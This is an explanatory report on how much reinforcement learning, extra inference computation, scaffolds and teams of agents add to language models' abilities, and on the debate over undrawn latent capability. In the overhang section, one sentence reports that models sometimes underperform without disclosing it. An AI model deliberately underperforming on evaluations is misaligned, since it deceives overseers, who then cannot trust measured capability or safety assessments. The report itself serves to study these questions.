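By 256 attempts, the trained model had lost its lead over the base model, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But the mixed system solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. That difference is probably real (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), while the mixed system's lead over the base model is less certain (−0.3 to 10.7). Using the trained model for 92% of answers and the base model for the rest solved only 61.45%, so the benefit came from combining the two models within an answer.

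This result complicates the earlier finding. Training seems to have improved the model's judgement at certain points but also made its answers less varied, and the loss of variety hides the improvement in a comparison at k = 256. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

### Learning from problems the model never solves

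If the obstacle is that groups in which every attempt fails give no signal, one remedy is to supply a signal from another source. Cai and colleagues did this with a curriculum. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find those a model rarely or never solved, had a teacher model write solutions to 20 to 43 of them, and fine-tuned the model on these solutions. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and repeated the whole process twice.

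Across five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed 538 benchmark problems in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before.

This large change is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it first appears. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, and the earlier experiment with 29 worked solutions showed that a few dozen can draw out a lot of ability on their own. The starting scores are also strangely low. Their Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model. The model may therefore have failed some of the "unsolved" problems because it ran out of space or put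 its answer in the wrong format. The one-attempt results are unreliable too, since Cai and colleagues report both 63.9% and 46.1% for the same trained model on MATH-500.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner case, with no teacher. It introduces a new programming language, which no model could have seen in pretraining, for puzzles based on an old Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by patterns of coloured tape. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

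Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, with a reward equal to the fraction of test cases a program passed. Training with this reward alone soon stalled, with fewer than one program in ten thousand passing every test. When they used it only as a warm-up and then switched back to rewarding complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Its success rate on the test problems rose from 0% to 100%.

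It is hard to describe this as making an existing success reliable, because the model had almost never succeeded before the training. The 450 steps also involved roughly 350,000 attempts at one narrow family of puzzles, whereas other abilities can be drawn out with a single example. If latent capability is defined by how much effort it takes to draw out, this looks more like learning. The model surely relied on general programming ability from pretraining, and someone had to write tests that could distinguish a nearly right program from a hopeless one.

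Shi and colleagues use another method for groups in which every attempt fails. They show the model the correct final answer, have it write reasoning that leads there, and then train it to reason similarly without the hint. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 41.5% to 82.9% in ten hours of training, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. All these remedies add information that a pass-or-fail grade doesn't contain.

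### Longer and broader training

Yue and colleagues' own training run lasted only 450 steps, so the limits they found might apply only to short runs. The best-known attempt to train for longer is NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the main difficulty is that a model's answers become too alike early in training, which leaves it little to learn from. NVIDIA therefore sampled at a high temperature, skipped problems whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, and penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Whenever progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference copy with the current model and continued training.

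They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU hours. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. They started with a model distilled from DeepSeek R1 rather than a base model, so it had already been through the kind of training that helped in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

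Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. They found 2,388 questions that both the later version and its starting model solved at least once, 48 that only the trained model solved, and 175 that only the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

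On three kinds of puzzle, however, including a graph-colouring task with 20 points, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Prolonged training therefore seems able to extend what a model can practically solve, but in these tests it made few new questions solvable and put more out of reach.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides, proposing that early training concentrates on answers that are already likely and that only prolonged training gives rare correct answers a chance to become more likely. The measurements only partly fit this account. Wu and colleagues found that coverage on two benchmarks rose in the middle of training but ended below where it began. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%,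 even with formatting errors ignored. This gain doesn't show whether the model had learned to solve new problems or had become more reliable on ones it could already sometimes solve.

Sampling more answers per problem may help more than training for longer. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Continued training with 16 answers per problem raised its average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02, while sampling 512 restored progress. The formula for mixed groups suggests that this is because larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one less than 2% of the time, but a group of 512 does so about 40% of the time.

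### Combining known skills

An ability can be new even if it only combines abilities the model already had. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with made-up functions that transform strings of letters. A model that knew the individual functions had to predict the result of applying one to the output of another. They concluded that models acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by composing ones they have. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused the task and found that training on worked examples of some combinations, followed by reinforcement learning, generalized to combinations the model had not seen.

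The effect extends from toy strings to mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Models trained on these pairs also did better on chains of three than models trained on separate problems. Accuracy on the chains was 69.4% versus 40.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78.4% versus 58.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model. These are average success rates, so they don't rule out that the untrained models sometimes solved such chains.

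Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of models' solutions to a task that involves combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each expression as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models succeeded with more numbers than they had practised on and with tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes throughout training.

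*OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, trained models on two mathematical skills separately. They often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed problems that needed both. The difference may be that *OMEGA* left out every training problem that required the two skills together, whereas Yuan and colleagues and *Composition-RL* rewarded combinations directly. If so, combining skills is a separate skill, which a model can practise but doesn't automatically gain by learning the component skills. This doesn't always hold, since Sun and colleagues found that models trained on separate kinds of bouncing-ball simulation could often handle combined ones, though less well as these became more complex.

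Even rewarding combinations does little if the model never gets one right. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on composed examples first brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after fine-tuning and 61% after reinforcement learning.

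Lacking one of the skills a task requires is a more serious obstacle. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised basic operations on data structures, then had to build a structure that also required an operation they had not practised, splitting a set of points along one dimension. Practising the basic operations helped only slightly, while training directly on the new task helped much more.

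*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment. It used arithmetic in which unfamiliar symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10, so that a model's existing knowledge of mathematics would help less. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. One copy of a small Qwen model learned to work forwards, another backwards, and a third either way at random. All three solved about 80% of short problems.

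After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. Neither invented the method it lacked. The copy that knew both methods passed 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. This was a short run on one small model, but it shows that learning to choose among known methods can produce a large gain when earlier training has supplied those methods.

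### How much pass@k can settle

Much of this evidence comes from giving models many attempts, so lucky guesses are a concern here too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of finding the right one at least once in 256 attempts, and more than a 99.9% chance in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems when given 8,192 attempts, while the trained model solved 83.3%. That difference may reflect how widely each model's wrong answers were spread.

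Yue and colleagues took more care to rule out lucky guesses. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without working it out, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had valid reasoning in five of the six clear cases, and the trained model in four of six. These samples are small, and the programming results, where lucky guesses hardly matter, are stronger evidence.

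Finite sampling also limits what can be concluded from a failure. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking no training can make an impossible answer possible. Training can change whether the probability is large enough to matter. Any line between "solved" and "unsolved" therefore depends on the number of attempts, and problems near the line will cross it by chance. If a problem's success rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%, even though the model rarely solved it to begin with.

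Two models given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's, so the base model could have made about twice as many attempts with the same computation. The mixed system had to run both models at every token, so its 67.5% is more useful as a diagnosis than as a practical result.

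The largest gap in the evidence is that nearly all the comparisons use open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and training runs far smaller than those at the leading companies. A larger model may have more latent ability to bring out, which would make reinforcement learning look even more like elicitation. A much longer run on more varied problems, with partial credit and many attempts at each, may also teach the model more. Companies generally don't release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the models for which the answer would matter most.

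## What extra computation, tools and software add to a fixed model

Developers can also change how they run a model without changing its weights. They can let it write for longer before it answers, have it try many times, give it tools and a memory, or have many copies work together. These methods need little or no training, but most of them add to the cost of every task.

### Thinking for longer and trying again

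A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer immediately, it must do all the work in a few tokens. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets it refer back to earlier results. At first, people got this behaviour by asking a model to think step by step. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes this as the start of inference scaling, in which developers get better results by using more computation per question.

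Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and going back over an answer can make it worse. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on judging probabilities from evidence. The model scored about as well as people do when it answered directly, but worse than random guessing when it made 17 calls in a row, reconsidering its previous answer each time.

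The other simple way to use more computation is to make many separate attempts and pick one. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, wrote thousands of programs or more for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem did better than one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the larger model took about 100 times as much computation to train.

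AlphaCode could use so many attempts because it had tests to filter them with. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will probably produce a right answer somewhere in 256, but this is only useful if something can identify it. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. On average, the 256 attempts contain 2.6 right answers, which all pass, and 253.4 wrong ones, of which 12.7 pass. A random choice among the accepted answers is right about 17% of the time. More attempts wouldn't raise that percentage, because right and wrong answers would accumulate in the same proportion, but a verifier that accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers would raise it to about 91%.

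Without a verifier, the usual method is majority voting, which submits the most common answer. Voting works well if the model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick the wrong one, which is worse than relying on a single attempt. Voting also can't choose among long proofs or programs, since hardly any two are identical. These limits are a large part of why repeated sampling has helped so much in mathematics and programming, where tests and proof checkers are available, and why its benefits are harder to get elsewhere.

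### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a programming test and ten points on a history test are not the same amount of progress, so it is hard to compare methods tested on different tasks. Davidson and colleagues introduced compute-equivalent gain as a common unit. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance.
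2. Add the new method and measure performance again.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the method.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier, a second model trained to rate solutions, picked the best. Together they beat a version with 175 billion parameters that answered once. OpenAI had trained all sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so training computation was proportional to model size. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train as the smaller one, so adding the verifier improved results more than that increase in training computation did.

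Training the verifier took little computation. It used 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens per solution, for a total of 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the number used to pretrain GPT-3. But writing and rating 100 solutions took about 200 times as much computation as writing one. Since the computation needed to run a model is also roughly proportional to its size, each answer from the small model and its verifier took seven or eight times as much computation as an answer from the large model. The method therefore saves money for someone with a few hard questions, but is more expensive for a company that answers millions.

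The review sorted enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of those it examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold one. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are some of the estimates:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer |
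|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Looking up similar text in a stored collection | over 43 on one text-prediction test, less on others | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one group of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
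| Agent that searches, tests and revises | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on school mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Tools take little compute because they move part of the task out of the model. The model writes a request, such as a sum to calculate, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text. With such tools, a model of 6.7 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. Its developers had to fine-tune it to use tools when they would help, and smaller versions did not learn this well. The first two rows of the table therefore include a little training, while methods based on better data consist entirely of training.

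A scaffold can also give a model memory, by searching a store of documents for relevant passages or by saving the model's notes and showing them to it later. This lets the model use more text than it can take in at once, but the model gains nothing if the search returns the wrong passage or its notes contain a mistake.

A high compute-equivalent gain can mean that a method works very well, or only that more training would have done little for that task. If a bare model can't do the task at all, such as browsing the web, no amount of extra training would match the method, so the measure is meaningless. Some estimates also depend heavily on how the researchers extended a trend. One calculation for Minerva, a mathematics model from Google, gave a gain of 1,200,000, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning was probably also too high, because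 the large model in the comparison was trained on too little text for its size. Estimates from another family of models were much lower.

All these estimates also predate reasoning models such as o1. A model trained to reason at length already works step by step, so prompting it to do so probably adds little. Applying the 2023 figures directly to the models of 2026 would be a mistake.

### Why the gains do not multiply

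The gains from tools (20×), step-by-step reasoning (9×) and a verifier (26×) shouldn't be multiplied to estimate that the combination is worth 4,680 times more training computation. The three figures come from different tests, and a gain on one kind of question may not carry over to another. A calculator, for example, doesn't help with a question about grammar.

Even on a single test, different methods often correct the same mistakes. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and 20 of its 40 failures are arithmetic slips. A calculator would raise its score to 80. A verifier that could spot bad arithmetic among several attempts might also raise it to 80. Using both would still give 80, because the calculator would leave no slips for the verifier to catch.

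Some methods make others more effective. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, gives a verifier more to examine. But the effect of combining methods can vary widely. In the Minerva results, adding majority voting to the fine-tuned model raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 67 to 2,400 on a set of university-level problems. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish as developers add more methods for the same task, but they had too little data to test this. They also point out that voting and picking the highest-rated answer may be one-time gains, since there may not be a much better way to choose among a fixed set of attempts. They saw more room for improvement in tools and scaffolds.

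### Scaffolds and prompts compared with training

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an early comparison of agents built on different versions of GPT-4. It gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, writing a small web service or answering a research question. With the same simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 on 30%.

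METR then tried to improve the scaffold by adding better tools and having the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one of them. Success rose to 38%, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the full scaffold improved performance about as much as OpenAI's post-training had.

The results suggest that once a company has trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily get much more out of it by changing the software around it. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so better prompts might have achieved some of the 25-point gain from post-training. A bad scaffold can also hide ability. Two popular scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

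Javadov and colleagues asked more directly whether prompting can replace training. Alibaba gave its Qwen3 models a thinking mode in post-training, and users can turn it off. The researchers turned it off and ran the model in a scaffold called NeuReasoner, where one copy of the model acts as coordinator. At each step, the coordinator chooses two prompts from a fixed list, one for a kind of thinking, such as logic or reasoning about other people's beliefs, and one for a move, such as breaking up the question or checking an answer. Two more calls to the same model carry out these prompts separately, and the coordinator uses the results to continue or give a final answer.

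On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% with thinking off, 63.3% with thinking on, and about 69% with the NeuReasoner scaffold. The scaffold also scored slightly higher than the thinking mode on two other mathematics tests and slightly lower on a programming test. But it helped the 8-billion-parameter model much less than the thinking mode did. That model scored 25.6% with thinking off, 74.4% with thinking on, and 29.2% with the scaffold.

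The success at the larger size may be less impressive than it looks. In thinking mode, the small model matched or beat the large one on all three mathematics tests, which is odd and suggests that the large model's thinking mode was not working at its best. For mathematics and programming, the scaffold also included a Python interpreter, so the model had more help than prompting alone.

The researchers also used seven experiments from cognitive psychology, without the interpreter. They scaled the scores so that random choices got 0 and the average person got 1. NeuReasoner matched the thinking mode at judging probabilities at every model size, with scores of about 1.6. It was clearly ahead at the two larger sizes in learning which of several options paid best. It did worse than the thinking mode at decisions under risk. In one game, the player earns more money with each puff of air into a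 balloon, but any puff may burst it. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 in thinking mode and 0.06 with NeuReasoner, both far below the average person. In another game, the player chooses between slot machines whose payouts change over time. The thinking mode scored 1.18 and NeuReasoner 0.86. With the smallest model, though, NeuReasoner matched the thinking mode on the balloon game and beat it on the slot machines, so prompting isn't always worse for decisions under risk.

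NeuReasoner used 11 to 39 model calls per decision. To test whether its prompts helped beyond the extra computation, the researchers gave majority voting and repeated reconsideration the same number of calls. NeuReasoner beat both on four of six tasks with the smallest model and on all six with the largest. But the test didn't match the length of the calls. The plain model's answers were only one or two tokens long, while NeuReasoner wrote between 3,900 and 9,000 tokens per decision, and the thinking mode about 6,000. If the votes were as short as the plain model's answers, the competing methods had very few tokens in which to reason. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that both NeuReasoner and the thinking mode make the model write several thousand tokens before it decides.

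### Teams of agents

Dividing a task among agents lets them use more computation in the same time, and no single agent has to keep track of the whole task. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports an early example from June 2025, in which a lead agent that assigned searches to helpers did 90.2% better than a single agent in Anthropic's own tests. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and differences in token use accounted for about 80% of the variation in performance. Much of a team's advantage therefore seems to come from using more tokens, although moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget.

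According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. When those models work well as a team, some of that skill is in their weights, not just in the software that connects them. Teams also have their own problems, such as groupthink, where agents reinforce one another's mistakes.

Two runs in 2026 show how much teams of agents can do. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours. Scientific American reports that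 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used on a related problem. OpenAI denies the accusation.

The new model was still in training and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version partway through, so this was not strictly a test of fixed weights. The scaffold let agents run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages within their group. While working on the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million each. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, a count that includes the text they read, so agents can now make use of much longer runs.

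The software developer Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

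People made most of the strategic decisions. They chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids always flow smoothly and others to look for a counterexample. After nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from other problems to it and gave them the new solution to work from. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

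OpenAI's account doesn't include a run with fewer agents, or one with an older model in the same scaffold, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. The earlier result suggests the model mattered a great deal, since solving another major problem took only about a hundredth as many agents.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence about the scaffold. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the task was to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of agents did this in 11 days with about 6 billion output tokens, less than a twentieth of what the Navier–Stokes proof took. Anthropic describes the model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to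 formalise the theorem, considers the result important for formalisation but says it reveals nothing about mathematics.

In the first attempts, which failed, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform for group work on formal proofs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that agents who share a set of files get in one another's way, and that one change can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Their platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a hard theorem by assuming several smaller ones, each of which becomes a task for someone else. Once the agents have proved all the smaller theorems, the hard one is proved too. The shared map of theorems also served as a memory, so no single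 agent had to keep track of the whole project.

Anthropic's staff wrote very little during the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* mentions a one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments about priorities. The agents filled in a great deal of detail, 29,511 theorems in all, but they relied on existing work. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's large community library, and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. People had also designed Prove2Me.

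Lean made this division of labour possible, because nobody had to read 13 million lines of code to trust the result. But Lean can only confirm that a proof fits its statement, and the statement may not mean what its author intended. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit of machine-written formalisations in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original. In the Fermat run, agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the right one.

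A proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits, a security company, showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that a flaw in Lean let a bogus proof of the theorem pass as correct. Anthropic had also run its own proof of the theorem through an independently written checker, which accepted every step.

Anthropic repeated the exercise a few months later with 1,000 agents and an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The agents finished in 28.7 hours and used about a third as many output tokens, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT. They used an ordinary database and standard programming tools instead of Prove2Me. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up tables for assigning tasks, sharing notes and recording finished work.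 When almost everything else was done, the lead agent put about 750 helpers on the hardest part, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. The helpers split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and finished it.

The newer model could apparently build for itself much of the coordination that people had designed for the first run, which bears on whether agents can improve their own scaffolds. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also gave the agents in the second run a head start, with 59 intermediate results to aim for, definitions of the concepts involved, and 47 lemmas that the earlier work had already proved.

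## How much ability in current models has not yet been drawn out

Anthropic's agents first failed to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, then succeeded when given better software for working together. A leading model can therefore have abilities that its developer has not yet found a way to use. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of this ability there is. The best-measured part is the gain from giving agents a larger token budget, which on hacking tasks equals roughly a year of progress. Estimates of the rest depend on comparisons that can easily mislead.

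### The argument over the overhang

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, based his essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* mainly on the history of GPT-3. When OpenAI released the model, nobody knew about most of the abilities that people have since found by using it, building better scaffolds and examining its internals. Alfour thought the same must be true of the newest models, which companies study only briefly.

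Several people who replied in 2025 disagreed. One thought reinforcement learning had kept the gap from growing since GPT-4, and was most confident of this for the kinds of task used in training. He thought that spending as much on computation as a person's wages, or much more, might match the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at an impractical cost. Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a software repair test when given just a command line, and 74% with a better scaffold. He doubted that even the best scaffold available in three years would help more than waiting six months for a new model.

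A third commenter asked for one useful task that current models failed but could be made to do. Alfour listed methods, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, but named no task. He argued that the lack of an example proved little, because people had known much less about how to use models three years earlier. This is fair, but it makes his claim very hard to disprove. Reasoning models are probably the best evidence for it. Even the commenter who doubted scaffolds accepted that these models had revealed a gap in post-training.

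In a newer forum post, the writer sees no way to rule out that a strong team could get today's best models to do 95% of current AI research tasks, given four years and a tenth of the computation used for pretraining. According to the post, the last models that researchers explored thoroughly were BERT, a language model from 2018, and ResNet-50, an image model from 2015. Thousands of people worked on each for years. Developers now replace a base model in a little under a year, so careful work on the old one is rarely worth the effort. This explains why some ability would stay latent, but it doesn't show how much. It also suggests that developers would explore their models more thoroughly if AI agents greatly reduced the effort required.

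One commenter expected the gap between what models can do and what has been drawn out of them to grow as models advance, because current elicitation methods would gradually stop working. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models sometimes underperform without disclosing it, so a measured score can understate a model's ability.

### Older models with newer methods

Another commenter suggested testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with today's best methods. If a 2024 model did much better with 2026 prompts, scaffolds and post-training, the improvement would show how much ability people had missed in 2024.

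Nobody seems to have published a test that applies the full range of current methods to an older leading model. METR did part of this when it compared versions of GPT-4 and found that later post-training and a better scaffold raised the success rate from 5% to 38% without new pretraining. Some apparent limits of a model are faults in the software around it. METR found that one borrowed scaffold did very poorly until staff added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long.

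More recent numbers come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares models on hacking challenges with different limits on tokens. It measures each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model has an 80% chance of success:

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
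|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The leading edge | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

The weaker model outperformed the frontier when it had the larger budget, but stayed well behind when the budgets were equal. So an older model can sometimes match a newer one, but only if the newer one doesn't get the same budget.

AISI had earlier estimated that the leading horizon doubled every 4.7 months when models had 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate, a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7), would take about 13 months. The weaker model's sixfold increase would take about 12 months. Both figures are close to the top of the commenter's range of 6 to 12 months, though the increases required 20 times the tokens and the tasks were all of one kind.

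The figures do not support his guess that the gap had stopped growing. For models released over the past year, AISI found that progress was about 60% faster when it measured horizons with the larger budget. For example, a doubling time of five months would fall to about three. In separate tests, AISI and the security company Irregular found that larger budgets substantially helped both older and newer models, but that newer models made better use of them.

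This may not all be unused ability. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) separates using more computation on a given task from completing larger tasks, which naturally need more. In AISI's measurements, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. An agent with a low token limit may therefore fail a 14-hour task for the same reason that a person given two hours would. If companies already let their agents run long enough for such tasks, the low score comes from a flaw in the test and doesn't show ability that they have yet to draw out.

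Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on public software benchmarks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

AISI's tests also give weak evidence of hidden ability in the newer models. These models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Chance would account for some of these results. But a model that is better overall has probably not lost the underlying skill in every case, so a different prompt or scaffold might recover some of the lost performance.

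A fuller test would also have to retrain the older model, which would make the result harder to interpret. If a newer model wrote the training examples, the older one might learn new skills from them instead of showing the ones it already had. Developers also train new models to use particular tools, so an older model may do badly in a current scaffold only because the tools are unfamiliar. Even a perfect test would measure only what people had missed in the older model. It could not include methods that nobody has invented yet, which matter most for the gap in today's models.

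### Trained and neglected kinds of work

Companies do most of their reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding. The commenter who thought the gap was stable proposed setting a rough upper limit on latent ability by assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy work as it is at the tasks it was trained on.

Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives Greenblatt's best guesses for the start of April, before Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He thought AI systems could often do work that would take the best human experts many months, if the work was easy and cheap to check. On randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company, weighted by value, he guessed that the best model matched a typical engineer only on tasks that take the engineer up to about 5 hours. Assuming a 160-hour working month, even one month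 is 32 times as long.

Most of that difference may have nothing to do with latent ability. The months-long tasks involved custom scaffolds and a great deal of computation, so the systems being compared differed as well as the kinds of work. A program that checks answers also helps during the task itself, because an agent that makes a serious mistake can see that its code doesn't work and try something else. Someone forecasting the next decade gets no such correction, and better training would not provide it. Greenblatt saw little progress on tasks that are very hard to check. He thought the sloppy reasoning he saw there came from some mixture of limited ability, badly aimed training and a reasonable preference for speed.

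Some of the failures look like poor elicitation. According to Redwood Research, agents in very long runs can become convinced that something is impossible when it isn't, or give their helpers overly specific instructions. Adding a person can help substantially, even one who knows very little about the project. If so little outside information is enough to rescue the work, the model probably already had most of the ability it needed.

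The 2025 commenters disagreed about a similar case, in which AI agents ran a small shop or operated a computer through its screen. One had seen the agents make mistakes that he saw far less often when models wrote code, and blamed a lack of scaffolding and training. Another thought models were simply worse at using a screen than at coding. Comparing scores can't show who was right. A better test would be to train the model on a few examples of the neglected task and see how much it improves.

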